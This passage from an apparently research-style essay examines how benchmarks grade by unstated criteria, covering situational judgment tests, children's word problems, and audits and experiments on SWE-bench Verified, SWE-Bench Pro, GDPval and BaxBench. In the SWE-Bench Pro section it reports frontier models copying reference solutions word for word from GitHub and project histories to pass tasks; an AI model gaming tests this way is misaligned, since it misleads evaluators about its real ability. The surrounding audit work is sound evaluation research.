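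The researchers began with a commercial test of teamwork, which has 35 questions with four possible responses each. Random guessing would give a score of about 9. The 436 students and working adults in the study averaged 20.6 with the situation descriptions and 17.7 without them, so they still had about three quarters of their advantage over guessing when the descriptions were removed. The researchers then gave more than 500 pilots ten questions each on flying, teamwork and integrity. The pilots averaged 19.7 out of 30 with the descriptions and 16.5 without them, again keeping about three quarters of the advantage.

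Deleting the situation made no significant difference to 43% to 71% of the questions, depending on the study and on how strictly the researchers corrected for making many comparisons. The situation may still have mattered for some of these questions, because a study can miss a small effect. The possible responses can also reveal the situation. In one question about flying, three of the four responses involve declaring an emergency and switching off most of the electrical systems, so a pilot can tell roughly what has gone wrong.

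To find out how people answer without the situations, Krumm and colleagues asked 40 people to think aloud. Many relied on general rules, such as that every opinion in a team deserves to be heard. Participants chose the right response about 60% of the time when they gave this kind of reason, compared with 36% when they did not. Correct answers based on such rules are equivalent to a model passing a test item by relying on its prior.

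Such a prior can still be useful. Freudenstein and colleagues note that situational judgment tests predict overall job performance well, and rules that suit most situations on a test probably suit most situations at work. The test is less informative about situations where those rules fail. A candidate who always prefers to consult the whole team would do well on many of the questions but would respond badly to a fire. Krumm and colleagues found that the situation tended to matter more when the responses were specific, such as how to involve a team when training material is needed urgently. A designer who wants to test judgment instead of habit could therefore write responses that are sensible only in some situations.

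### Children who answer a different question

The people in these studies mostly benefited from their assumptions about the test, but schoolchildren often lose marks on arithmetic problems because of theirs. In 1994, Lieven Verschaffel, Erik De Corte and Sabien Lasure gave 75 fifth-graders ten pairs of word problems. Plain arithmetic was enough for one problem in each pair, but the other also required some thought about the real world. For example, the children had to work out how many one-metre planks Steve could get from four 2.5-metre planks. Arithmetic gives ten, but the right answer is eight, because he can't join the leftover half-metres.

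The Colorado Department of Education, which describes the experiment for teachers, reports that in this and later studies the vast majority of children, sometimes more than 90%, ignored the difficulty and simply did the calculation. A 1980 study asked first- and second-graders an even odder question: how old is a ship's captain if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board? *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78% of the children answered 36 or did some other calculation with the two numbers.

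Many researchers in mathematics education think the children understood planks and ships but were following the "rules of the game" they had learned in their classrooms: every problem has an answer, and the way to find it is to do something with the numbers. By those rules ten is the correct number of planks, and a child who answers eight risks being marked wrong. *Reconceptualising Word Problems as Exercises in Mathematical Modelling* (Verschaffel, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2010) reviews the argument that the usual way of teaching word problems discourages children from thinking about the real situation.

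Some direct evidence supports this. In interviews, some pupils who had given unrealistic answers said that school problems and the real world were separate things. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a study of trainee teachers (Verschaffel, De Corte and Borghart, 1997) as evidence that teachers may approve unrealistic answers and perhaps even treat realistic ones as mistakes. If so, the pupils were right about what their teachers wanted, and failed because the researchers had different criteria.

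A general warning that the problems were harder than they looked did not help significantly. The children may have been unable to see the difficulty, or the warning may have been too vague. A child could just as easily have taken it to mean that she should calculate more carefully as that she should think about sawing wood.

In a famous test by the psychologist Jean Piaget, an adult lays out two equal rows of counters and a child agrees that they have the same number. The adult then spreads one row out and asks again. Young children often say that the longer row now has more, which Piaget took as a sign that they did not yet understand number. In "Conservation accidents" (1974), James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson thought the children might be reacting to the adult, who had deliberately changed something and then asked about it. In their version, a "naughty" teddy bear disturbed the row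 as if by accident, and many more of the four- to six-year-olds gave the right answer.

The counters and the question were the same in both versions, so children's answers in the original test must have depended partly on how they interpreted the adult. But the new version may also have a flaw. A child who watched the bear and ignored the counters would probably repeat her first answer, which happens to be correct. Researchers could rule this out by having the bear sometimes run off with a counter, so that "the same" would be wrong.

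### Language models on the same word problems

Strohmaier and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 39 of the classic problems and 248 other word problems. Each model tried every problem five times, and a researcher graded the answers by hand. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, answered 51.3% of the classic problems acceptably, and GPT-5 answered 80.0%. On a sample from GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, the two models scored 82.6% and 98.0%. Later models are much stronger than all five, so the types of mistake matter more than the scores.

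The models were fairly good at problems like the one about planks, where the solver has to supply a fact about the world. OpenAI's o3 supplied the fact in 85% of its answers to such problems. The models did worse on problems that make no sense. They usually refused to give the captain's age, but often calculated an answer when the nonsense was less obvious. o3 treated 29% of the nonsensical problems as if nothing were wrong. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models frequently proceed as if an unreasonable problem were well posed.

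Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models "don't make sense of word problems", arguing that they go directly from the text to a solution without picturing the situation as a person would. But some of the answers fit the classroom explanation just as well. GPT-4.1 calculated that a girl called Jill had −3 peaches and added, "which is unusual, but let's continue as per the math". It noted that the result was unusual but finished the sum anyway, much as a pupil might. The researchers did not accept such answers to nonsensical problems.

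The prompt may have encouraged this, because the researchers began it by telling the model that it was solving a mathematical word problem. They included that line because pupils normally know when they are solving one. They think models would do better if asked to consider the real world, but they did not test this. They used the classic problems as published, so some of the correct answers may come from memory. For 20 other problems, from the international school test PISA, they wrote new versions to guard against that.

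Models may have learned from existing benchmarks the same rules that children learn in classrooms. Of the 213 studies that Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed, 146 used GSM8K, where plain arithmetic is nearly always enough. They also judged nine of 100 randomly sampled problems from SVAMP, another popular benchmark, to be nonsensical. The SVAMP answer key still gives a number for each of these nine, so a model that says the problem makes no sense is marked wrong, even though it is right by the researchers' standard.

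### From people to models

The methods of these studies apply to models better than the correlations do. If test-takers, whether pilots or language models, can choose the right response without reading the situation, a right response is poor evidence that they read it. Researchers could also ask a model, as they ask job candidates, to guess what the grader will check, and then compare its guesses with the real criteria. The model wouldn't have to describe its own reasoning accurately, because researchers would only be marking the guesses. The question might lead the model to consider criteria it would otherwise have missed, though, so it would be best to ask after the model has finished the task.

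The correlation of .27 between identifying criteria and job performance is much less likely to hold for models. People presumably learn to read assessors in much the same way as they learn to read bosses and colleagues, so those who are good at one are probably good at the other. A model may have learned to guess what graders want from thousands of benchmark-like tasks, which need not make it any better at guessing what a customer wants. It is hard to use correlations to test whether these two abilities go together in models, because there are few leading models and many are versions of one another.

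Models also lack the social setting that explains many of the human results. Kleinmann and colleagues list the assessors' reactions and other candidates' behaviour among the clues that applicants use. A model taking a benchmark usually has only the prompt, the files and what it learned in training. It has no teacher to please or adult experimenter whose intentions it must guess. Training that rewards a single numerical answer could affect models much as classrooms affect children, but the studies of children can't show that it does. A better test would be to tell a model that Steve needs the planks for a real bookcase and see whether it stops answering ten.

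## Audits that compare instructions with what the grader checks

The most direct way to find unstated criteria is to compare each task's instructions, as the model received them, with the hidden tests and the reference solution. Auditors list each requirement in the tests that the instructions omit and ask whether a competent solver could have known it. If not, they count the task as flawed. They generally leave inferable criteria in place, so a benchmark that passes an audit can still reward habit or memory as well as understanding.

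### OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, the 2023 predecessor of SWE-bench Verified, used the same format, with tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI wanted to use it to track how well models work on their own, but its staff found tasks that looked nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. A programmer could reasonably fix the setting, but the maintainers decided to retire it. The hidden test accepts only a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion that the model can't see.

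OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each. They rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the problem report was and how prone the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave a 2 or higher on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified reports and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% overall, so at least four in five of the underspecified tasks also had unfair tests. This overlap makes sense, because a vague report does little harm when the tests accept any sensible solution.

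The removal rule was strict. Three developers who each objected to 15% of tasks at random would together remove 39% of them. OpenAI acknowledged that it had probably thrown out some good tasks to be more confident in the rest. It released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks could explain part of that rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty.

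By early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified and had nearly stopped improving. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second audit. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that wasn't in the task description. The other 5.1% had other kinds of faults.

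The task pylint-4551 has the first kind of fault. A user asked that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, read Python's type hints, so that a diagram could show, for example, that a value called "a" is a string. The programmer who made the fix put part of the work into a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden test file begins by importing that function. If the model's solution has no function of that name, the import fails before any of the tests in the file run, and the model fails the task even if its diagrams are perfect. A model might guess the name, since the same module has a function called get_visibility and Python programmers often call type hints annotations. But get_type_hint would have been just as good a name, and a solver could not have learned from the project which one the tests would import.

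In sympy-18199, the tests check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. Sympy is a mathematics library, and its function nthroot_mod finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder on division by p. A user reported that the function misses zero when zero is a correct answer. The programmer who fixed this also fixed two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three, but the task description contains only the report about zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero correctly and then failed the tests for the other two problems. One of those two fixes lets the function divide by numbers that are not prime. A careful solver might well notice that limitation without knowing that the tests require removing it.

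OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. In Latent Space's interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said that, for small gains among models already near 80%, the benchmark was starting to measure how well an agent guesses a function's name. She still thought it measured something useful about fixing small bugs. She also said that a solver who passes a test of extra functionality has probably done a very good job, although one who fails may have done a good job too. Passing is good evidence only if the solver has not memorised the fix, and OpenAI found signs that some models had.

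### What the 59.4% is a share of

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, and flawed tasks are more likely than sound ones to produce such failures, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for all of SWE-bench Verified. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If the engineers judged those tasks correctly, the benchmark's error rate is at least 16%. It could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks, and o3 may have passed some flawed ones by guessing a name or remembering a fix.

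Brand and Denain (2025) gave an earlier, lower estimate in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They checked by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid, and they thought a more lenient standard would put the figure close to 5%.

Whether a task counts as invalid depends a lot on the standard used. In one of Brand and Denain's invalid tasks, the problem report said that a program mishandled negative hours, but the tests also checked negative minutes. They counted the task as an error because they wanted an upper bound. Many programmers would say the minutes could be inferred, since anyone fixing the hours should wonder about them too. OpenAI's count is probably the better guide, because at least six of its engineers reviewed each task in the group. Epoch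 AI, the research group that published Brand and Denain's work, now has the label "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* benchmark page, but the page still gives the 5–10% estimate.

The second audit also showed how much the first had missed. Each task in SWE-bench Verified had passed review by three developers in 2024, and a severe rating from any one of them could have removed it. All three reviewers of pylint-4551 let it through. OpenAI's Olivia Watkins told Latent Space that faults are much easier to find when reviewers can compare the tests with a capable agent's best attempt. There were no such agents in 2024, and a reviewer who sees an import line in a test file may not check where the imported name came from.

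### SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose makers had added written requirements to the problem reports. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after another audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so both counts may be too low.

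OpenAI called a prompt underspecified only if the missing requirements were "not reasonably inferable". It said many of the faults arose because programmers had written the tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

The scores on SWE-Bench Pro were higher than expected if so many tasks were broken. The best model passed 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks where the tests were too strict, the prompt left out something essential, or the prompt was misleading. With the agents' lower count, that figure is at least 26. The model may have guessed well on some of these tasks, and the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

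Copying is another possible explanation, because a model that copies the reference solution meets every unstated criterion without inferring any of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which describes Scale AI and Reflection AI's repair of the benchmark, reports that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. Only 237 of those solutions held up once the researchers blocked access to GitHub. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied solutions from projects' histories.

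Many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro are not unstated criteria. The Decoder describes a task whose instructions ask for one space where the hidden test expects two. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The instructions are clear, but the tests preserve a mistake by the original programmer, who made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". To pass, a program must treat "3 is not one of these values" as false even when 3 is absent from the list.

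The repair team fixed or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks. In 247 of these, the main problem was the grading setup or the environment, such as a script that ran so many unrelated tests that it ran out of memory. In only 141, about 19% of the benchmark, the main problem was that the tests required something the instructions never stated. Most of these 141 needed only a short addition to the instructions. In one task, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, they used its folder's name, "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

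### One auditor for 168 benchmarks

These audits took a lot of expert time and covered only coding. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that audits tasks of any kind and ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged at least one major fault in 25.7% of tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
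| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Multimodal (images and other media) | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |

Coding has had the most scrutiny, yet it has nearly the lowest rate in the table. Wang and colleagues suggest that fields with elaborate environments or subtle grading leave more room for unstated assumptions. The answer to a mathematics problem is usually one number, while safety benchmarks are often graded with a rubric or by another model. Safety has the highest rate, and developers may use safety scores to argue that a model is safe.

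The 25.7% includes every kind of fault, including wrong answer keys and missing software, so the share of tasks with arbitrary criteria must be smaller. Problems with the instructions account for 65% of the major faults in mathematics and 69% in science, while problems with the grading account for more than half in safety and retrieval.

The auditor also makes mistakes. Experts checked 56 of its major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks, and they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. On 25 findings from SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor could also read records of models attempting the tasks, they fully agreed with 92%. Wang and colleagues also found that the auditor had caught 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had decided to fix. False alarms push the 25.7% up and missed faults push it down, and the checks are too small to show which effect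 is larger.

Wang and colleagues treat the maintainers' fixes as independent evidence. The maintainers had not seen their findings, but Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarks as Software* that the fixes came partly from a similar auditing agent, with people reviewing its proposals. Two such agents may overlook the same problems.

Buchanan and colleagues ran a cleaner check of their own agent on 34 tasks chosen at random from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. The agent flagged 14 tasks. The collection's makers reviewed all 34 by hand, including those the agent had not flagged, and confirmed 12 of the 14. They also found faults the agent had missed, including a question with two plausible correct answers.

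### Reviewers who have seen the answer

Every auditor, human or machine, has to judge what a solver could have known, and nearly all of them read the reference solution first. What they have seen could bias them in either direction. Someone who has just read code that strips ".app" from a folder name may think anybody would have done the same, and so conclude that solvers could have inferred an arbitrary criterion. A reviewer who has watched a strong model fail may be too ready to blame the task.

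On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers formed a judgment before looking at the agents' analysis or any model's attempt. This guards against the second bias but not the first. Watkins believed that the reviewers for SWE-bench Verified could see the models' solutions. OpenAI gave no estimate of how much either bias changed the verdicts.

Whenever an engineer repaired a task for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* by rewriting its instructions, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team kept the new text only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This shows that at least one competent person can pass with the new instructions, but not that competent people would have failed with the old ones, because nobody gave the old ones to a fresh engineer. Giving them to several engineers per task would replace the five imaginary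 developers in Wang and colleagues' rule with real ones, but it would be expensive, since the repair already took 23 engineers 404 hours.

A program can do part of this audit for names without any judgment. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes listing the new names that the reference solution defines and the hidden tests use, or that the tests define and the solution uses. A test can reject a working solution over a name only if the name is on that list. Among 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 66 had at least one such name, with an average of 2.4 each. Among 142 tasks from FEA-Bench, which asks models to add features to software, 44 did. The list includes these names whether or not the instructions supply them, and a solver might guess some of them from the project's naming conventions. It leaves out requirements about behaviour, such as the one about "Sample.app".

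### Tests that accept too much

Auditors who look only for unfair failures will conclude that models are better than their scores suggest. Others also look for undeserved passes. The June 2026 paper *Life After Benchmark Saturation* corrected 15 tasks with errors in CORE-Bench, the benchmark on reproducing scientific results, and 20 tasks that a model could pass by a shortcut.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 solutions that recent models wrote for five coding benchmarks and that passed the benchmarks' tests. For each solution, an AI agent read the task's instructions and wrote new tests for requirements that the solution might have missed. A test counted against the solution only if the reference solution passed it, the model's solution failed it, and a second agent agreed that the instructions required the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 34.4% of the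 solutions violated their instructions. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro. Longer instructions may explain part of that gap, because they contain more requirements for a solution to violate.

It is hard to test for undeserved passes without adding new unstated criteria. One solution that Yao and colleagues rejected let users assign values to an array in reverse order, as the task asked, but failed when the values came from the same array, a case the task did not mention. A strict reader would say the feature has to work for every array, while a more lenient reader would say the new test is as unfair as some of the old ones.

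Yao and colleagues also tried a method that took less work, running each new test on every other solution to the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this method rejected 63.6% of the passing solutions, but the full audit had rejected only about half of those. They attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified instructions.

Estimates of how often benchmark tests accept wrong solutions vary widely. Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, took 30 random tasks from each of the two benchmarks and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, while DeepSWE's tests accepted wrong ones only 0.3% of the time. But Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing solutions on DeepSWE. The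 0.3% and 43.5% figures may have different denominators, but that can hardly explain such a gap. Datacurve's model judged solutions by reading them, while Yao and colleagues' agent searched for inputs that would break them. Such a search finds more faults, including some that no ordinary user would encounter.

In one small random sample, all the errors lowered scores instead of raising them. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a system that builds coding benchmarks automatically. The system's developers asked three engineers to check 58 of the grader's verdicts, and the engineers rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed a solution to a task whose description omitted details of the real fix. Whether scores are too high or too low overall thus depends on the benchmark, and an auditor who looks for only one type of error can't tell which.

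### What happens to scores and rankings

When Wang and colleagues removed flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. The higher scores are only limited evidence that the flagged tasks were unfair, because flawed tasks are often also hard, and removing any hard tasks raises scores.

Repairing the tasks is a better test because the same tasks stay in the benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues report on the repair of Terminal-Bench 2. Before release, its tasks had been reviewed by humans and AI and tested for ways to cheat, but they still found faults in 28 of the 89. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task asked for a faster database query, but the grader also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. Other tasks had broken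 because websites or software they depended on had changed since release.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. Their fitted line implies that an agent scoring 60% on the old version would get about 64.5% on the new one, and the largest change for any agent was 12 points. Five tasks accounted for nearly two thirds of the total change on the repaired tasks. Pass rates on those five rose from 15% or lower to above 50% after the repairs. The old tests had often rejected valid solutions to these tasks.

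The order of the agents hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. The faults in this benchmark mostly lowered the scores of all the stronger agents, though in theory a strict hidden criterion can put a weaker solver ahead of a stronger one. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and stating what the grader checks doesn't help a solver that can't do the work. Some repairs also made the tests stricter. The audit matters most for comparisons between agents with similar scores. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, gained three places without any change to the model.

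## Experiments that add or remove the missing requirements

Experiments show what models do, whereas audits rely on reviewers' opinions about what a solver could have known. Researchers give a model the same tasks twice, with the same grader, but state the criteria in only one condition. Apart from chance, any difference between the two scores comes from the instructions.

### SWE-Bench Pro without its requirements

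In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on their own benchmark. Its instructions have up to three parts. The problem statement resembles an ordinary problem report. The requirements specify details that the tests check, down to the exact wording of an error message. The interface gives the name, location, inputs and outputs of any new function that the tests use.

One task comes from Open Library, a project that aims to give every published book its own web page. According to the problem statement, the program should look a book up in Google Books when Amazon has no data on it. Under the requirements, the list of accepted sources must also contain the exact label "google_books", the lookup should happen only if two settings in the web request are both on, and new source records must not replace existing ones. The interface lists functions such as "process_google_book"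 and the file where each belongs. Some of these criteria are arbitrary, since "parse_google_book" would have been just as good a name. A careful programmer could infer others, such as the rule against replacing existing records.

Deng and colleagues wrote that agents "should be able to solve the task using only the problem statement". GPT-5 passed 25.9% of the tasks when given all three parts, but only 8.4% when given the problem statement alone. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the tests, which they say accept only a narrow set of solutions and so reject valid ones when the instructions are less specific.

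The formula from the theory section, pass rate = q·e + (1 − q)·r, gives a rough idea of how often the models guessed right. Suppose that nobody passes without adopting the grader's criteria, so r is zero, and that stating the criteria raises q to 1. The pass rate with everything stated is then e, and dividing the lower pass rate by the higher one gives q:

- GPT-5: 8.4 / 25.9 ≈ 0.32
- Claude Opus 4.1: 8.2 / 22.7 ≈ 0.36

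When the models could do the work, they met all of the tests' unstated criteria about a third of the time (q ≈ 1/3). The difference between the two models is too small to mean much. This rate doesn't imply that the models guessed badly, since a model that meets each of five independent criteria 80% of the time would meet all five only about a third of the time.

These estimates are rough because the added text does more than settle the criteria. The requirements for the Open Library task name the files to change and describe when the program should turn to Google Books, so a model that reads them has less to find out and design. That raises e, so the true q is higher than the division gives. The models also had at most 50 turns and $2 per task, and a model that has to search the code for clues may run out of turns before it finishes.

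Other errors bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If some tests accept solutions that miss a criterion, r is above zero and the true q is lower. The same is true if the written requirements were incomplete, as later audits of the benchmark found.

The experiment also removed arbitrary and inferable criteria together, although only the inferable ones can reveal a lack of skill. Researchers would have to remove the names and the other requirements separately to tell how much of the fall came from each.

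### Removing only the names

*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to add whole features to Python projects. The prompt normally specifies each new function's name and how other code should call it. When the researchers deleted these specifications from a 30-task subset, GPT-5.1-Codex's score fell from 20.0% to 16.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 10.0% to 3.3%.

Without the specifications, GPT-5.1-Codex solved five tasks instead of six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved one instead of three. Zhou and colleagues call this a marked decline, but chance could explain a loss of three tasks. It is perhaps more surprising that any solution passed, since the tests call the new functions by name. The prompts still run to thousands of words, and the surrounding code may reveal some names. The models may also remember the projects, which are widely used public packages.

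The failures of Claude Opus 4.5 on the full benchmark show a different problem. The model often guessed the names and properties of code defined in other files instead of opening those files. An audit would rightly call such criteria inferable, because the answer was in the task materials. But the failures are weak evidence of whether the model understood programming.

### When human experts do the grading

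*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested missing instructions across a wider range of work. This OpenAI benchmark contains tasks from 44 occupations, and experts in each occupation rank unlabelled work by models and professionals. For one experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and what format the result should have. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, and the researchers report that it struggled to work out the missing context.

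This test differs from SWE-Bench Pro because a human expert can accept a solution the task's writer never thought of. Suppose a prompt no longer mentions that a budget should have one sheet per department. GPT-5 may put everything on one sheet, and the expert may not mind, or may even prefer it. In the formula, r is well above zero. Arbitrary criteria therefore lower a model's score less on GDPval, and a drop in its score is more likely to mean that the work was less useful.

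The comparison may still have been unfair to GPT-5, because the competing work came from a professional who knew the whole context. If the graders read the original prompts, they may also have penalised GPT-5 for missing details it was never given.

In another experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues added a general prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and check them before submitting, because many of its failures were formatting errors that anyone would notice on opening the file. The share of runs in which the model inspected its work this way rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. GPT-5 could already check a slide for text running off the edge, but it rarely did so unprompted. The prompt also contained technical advice about fonts and software, so the reminder to check may not account for the whole gain.

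### Defaults that change with the prompt

Yang and colleagues used a finer-grained version of the same design. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, such as giving travel advice. Each prompt stated ten requirements and omitted the other ten. Rotating which ten were stated let them compare how often a model met the same requirement when it was stated and when it was omitted. Omitting a requirement lowered compliance by 22.6% on average, but in the 41.1% of cases mentioned earlier, the models still met the omitted requirement almost every time.

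Yang and colleagues call this behaviour "fragile" in the July 2026 version of their paper. Changing which other requirements a prompt stated often changed whether a model met an omitted one. Compliance with omitted requirements had a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. After model updates, compliance dropped by more than 20% for 5.9% of omitted requirements, nearly double the rate for stated ones.

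This instability suggests that the models were often relying on priors. A travel adviser who understands why a hiker needs a weather warning will give one whether or not the client also asked for bullet points. But many of these requirements were preferences that three annotators considered important, and a competent adviser could reasonably skip some of them, so a model that skipped one did not necessarily lack the relevant knowledge. When a benchmark has unstated criteria, the score depends partly on how the rest of the prompt is worded, and most benchmarks use only one wording.

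### Knowing about security and applying it

Secure coding is a good subject for separating knowledge from habit, since a model may know how to block an attack but not do so unless someone mentions security. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application. In one, the server calculates the answers to sums that users send. The grader checks that the program works and then attacks it, for instance by trying to get the calculator to run a harmful command. The basic prompt doesn't mention security, though few programmers would call the criterion arbitrary. Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs from each of the 11 models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

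*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compares three versions of the instructions on BaxBench's 28 scenarios. One did not mention security, another added requirements from a general collection on secure software, and the third added a reminder that BaxBench's makers had written to match their own attacks. The table shows how many of the working programs withstood every attack. FastAPI and Flask are Python tools for building web servers.

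| Set-up | No mention of security | General security requirements | Reminder matched to the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call, FastAPI | 17 of 26 | 18 of 21 | 23 of 27 |
| Agent, FastAPI | 16 of 23 | 15 of 18 | 20 of 22 |
| Agent, Flask | 18 of 24 | 16 of 19 | 15 of 18 |

Across all rows, 70% of the working programs were secure when the prompt did not mention security, 84% with the general requirements and 87% with the matched reminder. This looks like good evidence that the models knew more about security than they used by default. The matched reminder could have taught them which attacks to expect, but that is a less convincing explanation for the gain from the general requirements.

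However, fewer programs worked when the prompt mentioned security. Out of 84 attempts, the models produced 51 programs that were both working and secure when the prompt didn't mention security, 49 with the general requirements and 58 with the matched reminder. The general requirements raised the percentage only because fewer programs worked at all. Some of the programs that failed may have been so strict that they rejected legitimate requests. With numbers this small, even the gain from 51 to 58 could be due to chance.

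A model also has to identify which danger applies. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that predicts a program's likely weaknesses and adds the matching entries from a public catalogue of software weaknesses to the prompt. With these entries, 94.4% of the C++ code from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was safe, compared with 14.1% with random entries. For Java, the figures were 95.8% and 66.9%.

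Both prompts bring up security, so this model needed to know which weakness to avoid, not just that the grader cares about security. "Latent" in the title means that the model already had the knowledge, but the relevant entries may have supplied some of it. Irrelevant entries may also have distracted the model and made its code worse.

### When stating the requirements does not help

Stating the missing criteria does not always raise scores, because it gives the model more instructions to follow. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated only one, but GPT-4o met 85.0% when a prompt stated 19.

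Extra instructions can also interfere with solving the task. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) began with problems that a model had already solved and turned features of its correct answer into instructions. If the answer had used two linear equations, for example, the new prompt might ask for two linear equations. They added five such instructions to each problem, all of which the model's original correct answer had satisfied, and ran the model again.

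Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of these problems on average, and 85.0% of those that required combining facts from several documents. Many smaller models did much worse. GLM-Z1-32B, an open model, solved only 38.2% of the programming problems it had solved before.

The added instructions caused only part of the loss. Qi and colleagues selected problems that a model had solved once, and some of those successes were probably lucky. They tested six models on mathematics problems that they had reworded, without adding instructions, to be as long as the versions with instructions. The models solved 92.6% to 97.9% of these, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% with the added instructions, so the instructions lowered each model's score by about 3 to 8 percentage points. Some of the remaining failures were correct solutions that the automatic grader rejected because of their form, such as an answer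 without its unit. In those cases, the added instructions had led the model to miss a different formatting criterion.

For the SWE-Bench Pro estimate, longer instructions may therefore lower e as well as raise it. Qi and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may handle longer instructions better.

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the requirements early helps a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. In the benchmark, a simulated user asks for a change to some software and adds personal requirements as the work proceeds. For example, a shop owner who can't install software might ask for a preview and a way to undo the change. To pass, the agent has to complete the original task and meet every added requirement.

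GPT-6 Luna passed 19% of the 100 tasks when the user revealed the requirements gradually and 20% when the user listed them all at the start. Without the personal requirements, it passed 45%.

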